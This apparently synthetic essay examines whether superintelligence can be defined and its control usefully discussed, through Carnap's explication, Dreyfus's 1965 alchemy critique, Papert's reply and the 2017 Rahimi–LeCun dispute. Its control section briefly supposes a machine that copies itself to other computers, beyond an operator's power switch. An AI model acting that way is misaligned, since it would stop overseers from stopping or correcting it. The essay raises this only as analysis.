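# Whether the science of intelligence is mature enough to define superintelligence and to ask how it could be controlled

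## The argument and the terms it depends on

A superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. This is close to how the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. People worried about controlling such machines before the field had a name. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the worry back at least to 1951, when Alan Turing warned that machines might come to think more intelligently than people do. Turing added that even if people kept the machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", the species would feel greatly humbled.

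Researchers and critics disagree about whether anyone yet knows enough about intelligence to ask such questions usefully. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, holds that AI has advanced rapidly as a technology with limited conceptual clarity and little explanatory theory. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are much more hopeful about theory, but they too call present understanding "primitive" and say that engineers found their methods largely by trial and error. Critics often compare this state of affairs with alchemy, whose practitioners also got results without a theory to explain them. Some of them conclude that questions about controlling a superintelligence have no good answers because they have no clear subject. Maciej Cegłowski gave a well-known version of this argument in the Idle Words talk *Superintelligence*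 (2016). In steps, it runs as follows:

1. There is no theory of intelligence.
2. Without such a theory, nobody can define superintelligence.
3. Nobody can ask a useful question about controlling a thing that nobody can define.
4. Questions about controlling superintelligence are therefore premature.

A reader can accept or deny each step separately. Someone might agree that there is no theory of intelligence but deny that a definition has to wait for one, since people told hot days from cold ones long before physicists had a theory of heat. Someone else might grant that superintelligence has no definition and still find Turing's question about the power supply useful. A person who expects no such machine for a century may also call the questions premature, but for a different reason that doesn't depend on definitions. And some people accept that the theory is missing and conclude instead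 that nobody should build the machine.

The conclusion follows only if each term keeps the same meaning in every step. The theory missing in step 1 must be the theory that a definition requires in step 2, and the kind of definition that step 2 rules out must be the kind that a useful question requires in step 3. Both "theory" and "define" have several meanings, so a critic can easily prove a step under one meaning and then use it under another.

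### Training a neural network

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and much of the complaint about missing theory concerns them. A neural network is in effect a very long formula that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The formula contains adjustable numbers called weights, and Nguyen puts their number at millions if not trillions. Simon and colleagues describe a training run by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the sequence of simple operations that make up the formula. The data are examples, such as photographs with their correct labels. The task is a score, usually called the loss, that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the examples. The learning rule adjusts the weights, which start out random. At each step, the computer works out whether a small increase in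 each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ), where θₜ stands for all the weights at step t, L for the loss, ∇L for the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η for the size of the step.

Engineers choose the architecture, the data, the loss and the step size, but they do not write the rules by which the finished network tells a cow from a horse. Those rules end up spread across the weights, and Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the programmer does not really know which patterns in the data the system has used. Nguyen cites image classifiers that recognised cows much more readily in front of grass than on a beach. Nobody had programmed the networks to look for grass; they had learned the association from their training photographs. Developers of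 language models add later rounds of training, on examples of following instructions and on human ratings, but these also work by adjusting weights. Simon and colleagues stress that nothing in the process is hidden, since a researcher can record every weight at every step. They attribute the difficulty of understanding it to complexity, because the ingredients interact in so many dimensions at once that nobody can predict the outcome from the starting conditions.

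### What a theory of intelligence could be

Some people who ask for a theory of intelligence want a scientific explanation of what happens in a person or an animal that reasons and understands. Even a complete explanation of how children learn to talk would not provide a common scale for ranking a child against a chess program, or predict what a network with a quite different architecture would learn from a library of text.

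Others want a measure that ranks systems. Chess ratings, for example, rank players by their results and forecast fairly well who will win, but they do not explain how any player thinks or why a chess-playing network came to favour the moves it does. Researchers have also proposed measures for intelligence in general. In his 2008 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist Shane Legg called an agent intelligent to the extent that it can reach its goals in many different environments. He proposed a way to measure this and asked what a superintelligence would be on that measure. Manning's *Safe Superintelligence*, a book chapter that discusses the thesis, also covers the error of mistaking definitions and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for explanations. Nguyen likewise treats such formal measures as idealisations worth studying, not as the foundations of the field.

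A theory of why trained networks learn what they learn would be different again. Simon and colleagues propose to call it learning mechanics, by analogy with the branches of physics that deal with motion and force. It would start from the architecture, data, task and learning rule and predict, among other things, how well the trained network performs. Such a theory already exists for some simplified cases. In a deep linear network, where each layer only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, fairly simple mathematics describes the whole course of learning. But a full solution of that case neither places the network on a scale of intelligence nor explains human reasoning. Simon and colleagues hope the principles will eventually help explain brains, much as aerodynamics, which developed alongside aeroplanes, helped explain how birds fly, but that would be a further discovery.

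The claim that there is no theory of intelligence is true if "theory" means a complete explanation of minds, but only partly true if it means learning mechanics, parts of which exist. Several measures of intelligence also exist, though researchers disagree about whether they measure the right thing. This matters for step 2 because calling a system superintelligent compares it with people, and that comparison seems to need a ranking much more than an explanation. Nguyen makes a related point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to perform the full range of human cognitive tasks. An operational definition, which defines AGI by a procedure for measuring it, may let developers make progress towards it even without a scientific theory of intelligence.

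### Degrees of definition

People also mean different things when they call a term well defined. They may mean that it has clear cases, so that competent speakers agree about many examples even if they disagree about the rest, as with "warm". They may mean that there is a procedure for measuring what it refers to, as a thermometer measures temperature. Or they may mean that it has exact boundaries, so that every object falls either inside or outside. A term can meet one of these standards without meeting the others. For example, we can measure the temperature of any bath with a thermometer without having settled the temperature at which a bath becomes warm.

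Astronomers had no binding definition of "planet" until 2006. By then they had found several bodies similar to the nine recognised planets, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* recounts, and had no rule for what to call them. The International Astronomical Union then ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded only Pluto from the nine. It is still slightly vague about what counts as "nearly round", and astronomers did not need it to ask how far away Mars was.

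The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of move explication, which means replacing a vague term with a more exact one for some purpose. According to *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, explication begins with examples and informal explanations that settle which use of the old term is meant. Carnap then judged a proposed replacement by its exactness, similarity to the old term, fruitfulness (whether it helps people state laws and connect the subject to established theories) and, last, simplicity. These are all matters of degree, and similarity can be sacrificed for the others, as it was when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. A vague term may have several good replacements for different purposes, and none of them is the correct one. Carnap also held that a term needs explication only when it is too inexact for its purpose.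 If Carnap was right, step 3 cannot hold for every question about control, because some need an exact term and others do not.

Carnap's work on the word "confirms" shows how separating a word's senses can expose a faulty argument. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H absolutely when the probability of H given E, written P(H|E), exceeds some threshold, such as 0.9. It confirms H incrementally when P(H|E) is greater than P(H), the probability of H before the evidence. Evidence that raises the probability of H from 0.01 to 0.05 confirms it incrementally but is far from confirming it absolutely. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that a few plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap found that some of these assumptions concerned absolute confirmation and others incremental confirmation, and that the absurd result no longer followed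 once he separated them. An argument that mixes several senses of "theory of intelligence" can go wrong in the same way.

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected to explication, complaining that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "to change the subject". Carnap answered that many philosophical problems come from the vagueness of everyday words, so a problem that disappears under exact wording was never a real one. Strawson's worry still has some force for superintelligence, because a test score can be exact and have little to do with what made people anxious about powerful machines.

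The term "superintelligence" is fairly easy to apply to clear cases. A machine that outdid every specialist in every intellectual field would count, and a pocket calculator would not. Cases in between are much harder to classify because machines' abilities are uneven. AI systems have solved research-level mathematics problems but have also, Nguyen notes, asserted that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Nguyen traces conflicting verdicts on AI to this unevenness. One team of researchers judged the language model GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI because of the breadth of its abilities, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun, thinking of planning and reasoning, ranked current systems below a household cat. Müller objects that Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single dimension on which every agent has a place, and that neither discusses intelligence at any length in his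 books. If intelligence has many dimensions, a system ahead on all of them would still be more intelligent than the others, but when two systems each lead on some, there may be no answer to which is more intelligent.

A more radical complaint is that the word "intelligence" explains nothing. *The Futility of Intelligence*, a forum post by XiXiDu, argues that if readers delete "by using its superhuman intelligence" from a sentence about what an AI will do, or replace the phrase with "magic", they will expect exactly the same events as before. A reply compares "intelligent" with "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start and idle competitors, even without any account of the animal's muscles. Similarly, saying that a general won because he was intelligent rules out luck and superior numbers. Another commenter points out that this is hard to establish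 in practice, because one in sixteen generals of no special skill would win four even battles in a row by chance (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). The word therefore has some explanatory use, but applying it to a particular general or machine requires a way to tell skill from luck.

### Fields before their first paradigm

Carnap's method deals with one concept at a time. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962), in *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, described research in a whole field that lacks agreement on its foundations. Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean an achievement that draws researchers away from competing schools and leaves them plenty of problems to work on, such as Newton's *Opticks*. Before Newton, one school thought light was particles given off by bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another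 thought it was an interaction of the medium with something the eye gave off. Each writer had to rebuild the subject from scratch. Researchers did not agree on which facts mattered, so they collected them almost at random. Kuhn thought chemistry was in this condition before Boyle and Boerhaave, a period that includes much of the history of alchemy.

Kuhn thought such fields could still be productive. In the early 1740s, some investigators believed electricity was a fluid, although this theory could not explain some known attractions and repulsions. This belief led them to try to bottle the fluid, and at least two of them independently developed the Leyden jar, a device that stores electric charge. Benjamin Franklin's success in explaining the jar then became the best argument for the theory that later united the field.

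AI only partly fits this picture. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions of intelligence, and Nguyen recounts how early research programmes judged progress by their own standards and how the meaning of "intelligence" shifted whenever a machine succeeded at something previously hard. That looks like Kuhn's competing schools. But researchers agree a good deal on how to build systems, even though they disagree about what they have made, and Nguyen counts deep learning (the training of large, many-layered neural networks) as a paradigm.

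### Narrow and wide questions about control

A control question is any question about how people could keep an AI system within limits they set, correct it, or stop it. Müller distinguishes two senses of "the control problem". In the narrow sense, it is the problem of how humans can stay in charge of a system once it is superintelligent. In the wide sense, which many researchers call value alignment, it is the problem of how to ensure that an AI system turns out well by human standards.

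Step 3 is a problem only for the narrow question, because the wide question does not contain the doubtful word. Müller reports that an Amazon system for screening job applicants discriminated against women, presumably because the company's past hiring had done so, and that Amazon stopped using it in early 2017. People could ask whether the system was doing what its owners wanted, and whether to withdraw it, without defining intelligence. Parts of the narrow question can also be put in plainer terms. For example, whether an operator can cut the power to a machine that can copy itself to other computers is a question about copying and power supplies, however intelligent the machine may be.

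The missing theory still matters, and Nguyen thinks it matters more for alignment than for building capable systems. Developers can pursue capability by testing a system and improving its score. Alignment also concerns what a system must not do, including in situations unlike its training, and good benchmark scores are weak evidence of how it will behave there. Nguyen concludes that people need to understand whether a system keeps to its intended objectives outside the conditions of its training. Simon and colleagues add that it is difficult to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. These are reasons to expect that questions about control will be hard to answer, but a hard question can still have a clear meaning. Nguyen acknowledges that doctors often get reliable results with a partial understanding of the body. Medicine is an imperfect comparison, though, because existing theory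 often can neither predict nor limit the failures of AI systems.

Müller also argues that the narrow question is not premature because people who think runaway superintelligence is unlikely may be wrong, and the stakes are high enough to justify discussing it even at a very low probability. This is a fair reply to someone who doubts that it will happen. It is a weaker reply to someone who finds the idea too vague, because nobody can assign a probability to an event without at least some clear cases of what would count as one.

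## Dreyfus's 1965 comparison of AI with alchemy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI with alchemy in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), when AI was less than ten years old as a field. He pointed out that alchemists had been very good at distilling mercury from what looked like dirt. Their success encouraged them to spend several hundred years trying to turn lead into gold, which no chemical process can do. Dreyfus suspected that early successes were misleading AI researchers in the same way.

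Dreyfus taught theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), Dreyfus's students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation where his brother Stuart worked, then hired him to assess its AI research, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon led. RAND published his report over their objections.

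The paper does not define intelligence. In the same year the mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine", but Dreyfus asked only how far a digital computer could do what children do when they play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns. Anyone can check his claims against later programs without first defining intelligence.

### Early success and stagnation

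In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. He also predicted that within the same period a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics found aesthetically valuable, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

Dreyfus's paper appeared two years before these forecasts were due. Arthur Samuel's program for checkers (draughts) had beaten a former Connecticut champion, but chess programs were doing badly. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had written one that played legal but weak chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw followed with a more elaborate program, which lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960. The only improvement Dreyfus could see in nine years was that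 programs now used a full-sized board, though they still played poorly.

Dreyfus found much the same pattern in problem solving. In 1957 Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, or rules of thumb for narrowing a search. Dreyfus thought it significant that a later program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen.

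In translation, researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies spent about 16 million dollars on translation over the next ten years. Anthony Oettinger, who had produced that dictionary, later came to think the outlook for high-quality automatic translation was grim. The fourth field, pattern recognition, fits Dreyfus's account less well, since he wrote that it had no easy early successes. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but programmers usually had to specify the features to use.

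### Three things Dreyfus thought only people could do

Dreyfus attributed these difficulties to digital programs' lack of three human ways of handling information. He called the first fringe consciousness. In one recorded game, a chess player begins by noticing that an opposing rook is undefended. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people examine fewer than 100 positions when they analyse a move, so the player probably didn't find the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus proposed that cues from all over the board, of which the player is only vaguely aware, make one area look promising. The player "zeroes in" on it and only then starts counting out moves and replies. Programs could only count, and with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking six moves ahead means counting out 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences.

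People can also tell what is essential to a problem from what is accidental. The General Problem Solver, another program by Newell, Shaw and Simon, worked by repeatedly reducing the difference between its current state and its goal. To help it plan, the three divided its twelve rules of logic into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus argued that this division was the real insight, and that people had supplied it before the program started. A second program might make the division, but it would need its own way of separating the essential from the inessential, and so would any program written to help it.

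The third ability, ambiguity tolerance, matters most in language. In a story made up by the linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a boy looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know at once that this is a playpen, because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. Bar-Hillel thought that no program could work this out, since people know an effectively infinite number of such facts. Dreyfus added that people make a meaning only as exact as they need. "Stand near me" means a very different distance to a child in a crowd than to a fellow scientist at a bomb test site. He thought a computer would have to settle the meaning of every word before it could settle the meaning of any, so its reasoning would be circular.

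Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys physics and that a digital computer with enough memory and time could therefore, in principle, solve the equations describing it. But nobody knew those equations, and even the simplest reaction would take far too long to calculate. He also argued that such a computer would process information about the brain's chemistry, which is different from the information that the brain itself processes. He still described the limit on digital computers as one of principle, arguing that programmers could never put the facts of everyday life into the exact form that a computer needs.

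### Four areas and the "continuum" of intelligence

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and made a forecast for each.

| Area | What it covers | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic | Tasks in which meaning and context don't matter | Learning nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal | Tasks that depend on a context nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translating natural language, recognising varied or distorted patterns | Out of reach |
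| III. Simple formal | Tasks with exact rules and manageable calculations | Noughts and crosses, checkers, reading a typed page | Programmable |
| IV. Complex formal | Tasks with exact rules but too many possibilities to calculate | Chess, Go, proofs in branches of mathematics that no fixed procedure can settle | Out of reach except to a small extent |

Dreyfus wrote that significant progress in areas II and IV would have to wait for computers "of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example.

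Dreyfus used this classification to challenge a common way of talking about progress. In the anthology *Computers and Thought* (1963), Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman placed existing programs at the low end of a "continuum of intelligence". They saw no reason why researchers should not eventually reach the human level, because nobody had proved that an insurmountable hurdle stood in the way. Dreyfus replied that success in area III brings nobody closer to area II, just as the first man to climb a tree had made no real progress towards the moon.

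In a footnote, Dreyfus rewrote their passage as an alchemist might have written it. He replaced the continuum of intelligence with a continuum of substances suggested by Paracelsus, the Renaissance physician and alchemist, and the distant milestone with the philosopher's stone, which can change any element into any other. The rest of the argument needed almost no change, including the triumphant remark that no proof or theorem stood in the way.

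The parody is a fair criticism of Feigenbaum and Feldman's argument. Even if nobody has proved something impossible, it doesn't follow that current work is leading towards it, and Feigenbaum and Feldman had not explained how to measure positions on their continuum. But the parody gives no reason to think that intelligence comes in separate kinds. Dreyfus relied on his evidence that research had stalled to support that claim.

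### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, mainly attacked that evidence. In a long and often insulting draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to run together: that digital computers have some limit, that research had stagnated, and that the limit lay just beyond what programs could already do. The first claim is true but of little use, since neither computers nor people can settle every question in logic. Only the third gives researchers a reason to stop.

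Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert then arranged for him to play one written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. When a newsletter printed the game beside his remark, Dreyfus protested that he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction. In Papert's view, if Greenblatt's program was a significant development, Dreyfus had no reliable way of locating the boundary, and if it was not, the boundary lay somewhere beyond ordinary human play and was not near.

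Papert also complained that most of the programs Dreyfus discussed came from the 1963 anthology of early papers. Many were small projects full of bugs, running on what Papert called the "puny" machines of computing's first decade. Dreyfus never asked what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. He also wrongly claimed that a checkers program can explore every possibility as many as twenty moves ahead, which helped to put checkers in area III and chess in area IV. Papert answered that even five options at each turn would give 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, and a machine that checked a million a second would need about three years to choose a move. Checkers programs therefore had to take short cuts too, so checkers differed from chess only in degree.

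Papert gave the name "unthinkable fallacy" to deciding that a procedure is impossible because one cannot imagine it. His example was the supposed circle in which no word in a sentence can be interpreted until all the others have been. By the same reasoning, nobody could solve the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because x depends on y and y on x, yet the solution is x = 100 and y = 1. The example shows that mutual dependence does not make a problem unsolvable in principle. It does not show how to write down the constraints that link the words of an ordinary sentence, and Papert acknowledged that ambiguity was still a serious practical problem.

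Papert also defended Herbert Simon. Dreyfus had accused Simon of publishing an article in 1962 that made the chess forecast look almost fulfilled and left out the difficulties. Papert pointed out that the article was about rules for people to follow when looking for winning combinations, and that a paper by Newell only four months later, which Dreyfus himself had quoted, described the existing chess programs as mediocre. The charge of concealment looks unfair, although Simon's date for a machine champion was badly wrong.

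Papert's own expectations did not hold up very well. He thought that intelligence came from a large stock of knowledge and well-defined operations on it, so the main obstacles were shortages of money and of talented people. Starting in 1984, Douglas Lenat tried something close to this with his CYC project, which aimed to write down over a million pieces of common sense as explicit statements. By 2001, Brey reports, researchers no longer expected CYC to solve machine translation. Papert also made fun of "romantic" researchers who hoped intelligence would emerge from machines that were randomly connected, self-organising or merely unintelligible. That description fits modern neural networks fairly well, since they start with random weights.

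### The predictions as they stand in 2026

Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study forecasts about AI, reviewed Dreyfus's paper in 2012 and were impressed. They judged that Dreyfus, despite having no background in AI, correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade and often gave the right reasons, such as the difficulty of ambiguous language. They thought he erred by pushing his predictions to extremes and by not foreseeing that researchers would develop new methods. By 2012, computers could beat every human chess player and produce understandable translations of most texts.

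Dreyfus said which tasks would cause trouble and why, so he deserves more credit than someone who always predicts failure and is right whenever a field stalls. Armstrong and his co-authors also thought he seemed very knowledgeable about the AI work of the time, which is hard to reconcile with Papert's evidence about his reading.

His forecast for chess failed most plainly. In 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. It was a digital machine that relied on fast search and explicit rules for evaluating positions, so researchers had not abandoned the approach Dreyfus criticised. Brey argues that the result barely weakens Dreyfus's wider position, because chess has fixed rules and a practically finite number of possibilities, whereas medicine and economics do not. This is a reasonable warning against generalising from chess, but Dreyfus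 had put chess itself in area IV.

Go was much harder for programs of that type. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. It combined a search with neural networks, trained on games, that picked out promising moves and judged positions. This is quite close to Dreyfus's account of a person who zeroes in on part of the board and then counts out the moves. He was right that good play needed something besides counting, but he wrongly thought that a digital computer could not supply it.

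Dreyfus placed language in area II, which he considered completely closed to digital computers. This view still looked defensible in 2001, when Brey wrote that no program understood natural language well or could answer open-ended questions about a text. Chatbots now answer such questions routinely, and they easily interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen. The preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. People still argue about whether such systems understand what they write, but Dreyfus's forecast was about what computers would be able to do, and it was wrong.

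Ordinary phones now recognise their owners' faces from varying angles, and cheap software reads printed pages in almost any layout. Computers can do pattern recognition that Dreyfus thought impossible for them, but some still lack the judgement he thought it required. The classifiers that relied on grass to recognise cows, for example, had confused an accidental feature of their training photographs with an essential feature of cows.

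In mathematics, the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, after mathematicians had failed to settle it for about sixty years. Whether that counts as the "important" theorem of Simon's forecast is debatable. More recent results are much broader. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on 43 very difficult problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI has since released hundreds of manuscripts that it says an unreleased model wrote. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) that many come with proofs a computer can check, and that OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Until mathematicians examine the others, their correctness is only OpenAI's claim.

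### Whether neural networks vindicate Dreyfus

A defender of Dreyfus can reply that most of these successes came from neural networks, whereas Dreyfus was attacking the idea that thinking consists of simple, exact operations that a programmer could write out as rules. Brey explains that a network's knowledge consists of the strengths of its connections, which makes this knowledge more like a skill than a set of statements. Dreyfus later accepted that the basic assumptions of the neural-network approach were compatible with his view of intelligence.

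The defence works for Dreyfus's criticism of explicit rules, but not for his claims about digital computers, because neural networks normally run on them. In the 1965 paper he quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who imagined a computer that worked with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and whose individual components had no simple, easily described function. A trained neural network fits this description well. Shannon suspected that this would take a new type of computer, and Dreyfus was sure of it, but engineers eventually did it with software. When Dreyfus considered how a digital computer might imitate the brain, he thought only of solving the equations of its chemistry and overlooked that a network of greatly simplified neurons might be enough.

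Dreyfus was also pessimistic about neural networks once researchers took them up in the 1980s. A network has to apply past experience to new situations, and it is not obvious how it could pick out the relevant experience. As Brey presents the argument, a network would need to be as complex as a brain, with a body like ours and something like a human childhood, to generalise as well as a person does. Language models have acquired a very wide range of abilities without a body or a childhood. A follower of Dreyfus could still say that they depend on both indirectly, since they learn from text written by people who had them, and could cite the cow photographs as evidence that generalisation remains unreliable. This position is weaker than the one Dreyfus held in 1965, but not absurd.

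### Lead into gold

Dreyfus was mostly right about the methods of his time. Hand-written rules and heuristics did stall in translation and in recognising varied patterns, though they eventually succeeded in chess. He was wrong that digital computers could not do these things by any method. His own comparison allows for this, since he remarks near the end of the paper that people did get gold from lead about three hundred years later, after they had abandoned alchemy and learned to work on the atomic nucleus. The alchemists' goal was possible even though their method was hopeless. A resemblance between AI research and alchemy is therefore a reason to distrust the research's methods, and perhaps its timetables, but it does not show that what researchers are trying to make cannot exist.

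The alchemists' goal also had a clear meaning, since assayers could tell gold from brass long before physicists discovered the atomic nucleus. Winning a chess championship is just as easy to recognise, but there is no agreed test for superintelligence.

The history also shows that a run of failures is weak evidence of its cause. Dreyfus was right that something was wrong, but he blamed the digital computer, when much of the trouble came from what people had programmed it to do and how small it was. Anyone who relied on Dreyfus's paper to dismiss Good's ultraintelligent machine in 1965 would have been relying on this mistake. It also matters which fault a critic means by "alchemy". Dreyfus used the word because AI programs had stopped improving, whereas the researcher Ali Rahimi used it in 2017 because nobody could explain why the programs worked so well.

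## The 2017 dispute over machine learning as alchemy and the theory built since

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He meant that researchers were collecting tricks that worked well without understanding why. He was speaking at NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine-learning conference, where he and Benjamin Recht had won a test-of-time award for an earlier paper.

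According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi*, Rahimi credited the alchemists with real discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine. But they had also believed that they could turn base metals into gold, and the Scientific Revolution had to dismantle some 2,000 years of their theories. He worried because machine-learning systems had begun to affect healthcare and public debate, and he wanted such systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

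A few days later, he and Recht explained in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) that they hadn't meant the word as an insult and weren't asking anyone to slow down. The rigour they wanted was mostly better experiments, and only secondarily more mathematics. They complained that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks or trying things until they worked. They wanted researchers to work more like experimental physicists, who run simple, controlled experiments to find out what causes what.

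Several of Rahimi and Recht's examples concerned gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights. Two reports from users of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, showed that adding the same numbers in a different order could greatly change the result of training. In another case, a change in the software's rounding had ruined a training run. A colleague traced this to an ordinary bug that had rounded a setting of 0.999 up to 1 and caused divisions by zero, and Rahimi and Recht accepted the correction. They also pointed out that engineers tend to adjust their networks until gradient descent can train them. A learning rule that lowers the training error faster can then do worse on new examples, so the success of gradient descent partly reflects which networks it is used on.

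### Batch normalisation

Rahimi's best-known example was batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015. It makes the training of large networks faster and more stable. During training, a computer processes examples in small groups, or batches. For each number x that one layer passes to the next, the technique calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of x over the batch and replaces x with (x − μ)/σ. If the three examples in a batch give 2, 4 and 6, these become about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The network then multiplies the result by one adjustable weight and adds another, so training can still settle on a different scale.

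Ioffe and Szegedy said that batch normalisation worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". Each layer learns from the outputs of earlier layers, which change whenever those layers' weights change, so it has to keep adjusting. Normalisation was supposed to make those outputs more stable. This became the standard explanation, but Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt objected that nobody had rigorously shown it to be true, as *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) recounts. Rahimi made a similar complaint. He also greatly admired the technique, but he panicked on stage and left out the sentence praising it.

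Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the standard explanation, that batch normalisation helps by reducing covariate shift, in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They added random noise just after the normalisation step and changed its mean and spread throughout training, which made each layer's inputs less stable than in a network without normalisation. The noisy network still trained almost as well as the normalised one without noise, and better than the network without normalisation. They found no link between the technique's benefits and a reduction in covariate shift, and concluded that in one sense it might not reduce the shift at all.

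Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change. The slope at the current weights is then a better guide to the loss a short distance away, so the computer can safely take larger steps. Several other ways of normalising a network had a similar and sometimes stronger effect. This account is better supported than the old explanation, but it is incomplete because its mathematical part depends on certain assumptions.

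Rahimi was therefore right that researchers had accepted an explanation on poor evidence, and the kind of simple experiment he wanted showed this. The mistake did engineers little harm, because they got faster training whichever explanation they believed. It would have mattered more to someone using the explanation to predict when the technique would fail.

### LeCun's reply and the steam engine

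In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, called the comparison with alchemy insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He agreed that understanding was valuable but said that inventing new methods was too, and that inventions had almost always come before the theory that explained them. Lenses and telescopes came before the theory of optics, steam engines before thermodynamics, aeroplanes before aerodynamics, radio before information theory, and computers before computer science. He thought this was because theorists naturally prefer simple phenomena and study complicated ones only once they have become useful.

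LeCun also thought that Rahimi's attitude was dangerous. Machine-learning researchers had once abandoned neural networks for over ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked, because nobody could prove that training them would converge on a good answer. LeCun compared the researchers, who had turned to methods for which they could prove this, to people who look for their car keys under a street light although they know they lost them somewhere else. He said that criticising a successful field because its theory had not caught up was like criticising James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Sadi Carnot or Hermann von Helmholtz, who helped to explain heat and energy decades later. He thought that Rahimi should work on the theory if he was unhappy with it.

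Rahimi replied within hours that he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems. Synced reports that LeCun was happy with that but warned that simple theorems about neural networks might not exist. Physicists, after all, have no general exact solution for fluid flow or for the motion of three bodies under gravity. The comparison still gives some reason for hope, because physicists know the equations in both cases and can calculate very good approximate answers. Researchers also know the equation by which a network's weights change.

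The street-light story also has a less damaging reading. In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist agreed that nobody should refuse to use a method merely because it lacks a theory. But someone who wants to map the ground, rather than find something in particular, can sensibly start where the light is good and work outwards.

LeCun's history shows that a technology can work before there is a theory of it, but not that the theory will arrive or that people can do without it in the meantime. Carnot's work led to a limit on the efficiency of every heat engine, whatever its design. An engine that takes in heat at temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂, both measured from absolute zero, can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. With steam at 100°C (373 kelvin) and a condenser at 20°C (293 kelvin), that is about 21%. Watt could improve his engine without knowing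 this limit, but he couldn't have known how much improvement was possible. Thermodynamics also explained why the supposed perpetual-motion machines that inventors had built would never work.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, a machine ethicist, objected to the comparison in an interview with VentureBeat. He argued that telescopes and steam engines were built on natural science that people already understood. In his view, an engineer can design a dam for a stream or a great river because the same theory covers both, but large language models have grown beyond what anyone knows how to investigate. His history is only partly right. Spectacle-makers were selling telescopes by 1608, almost thirty years before Descartes published the law of refraction. Builders of early steam engines knew that air exerts pressure and that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum, but they had no correct theory of heat.

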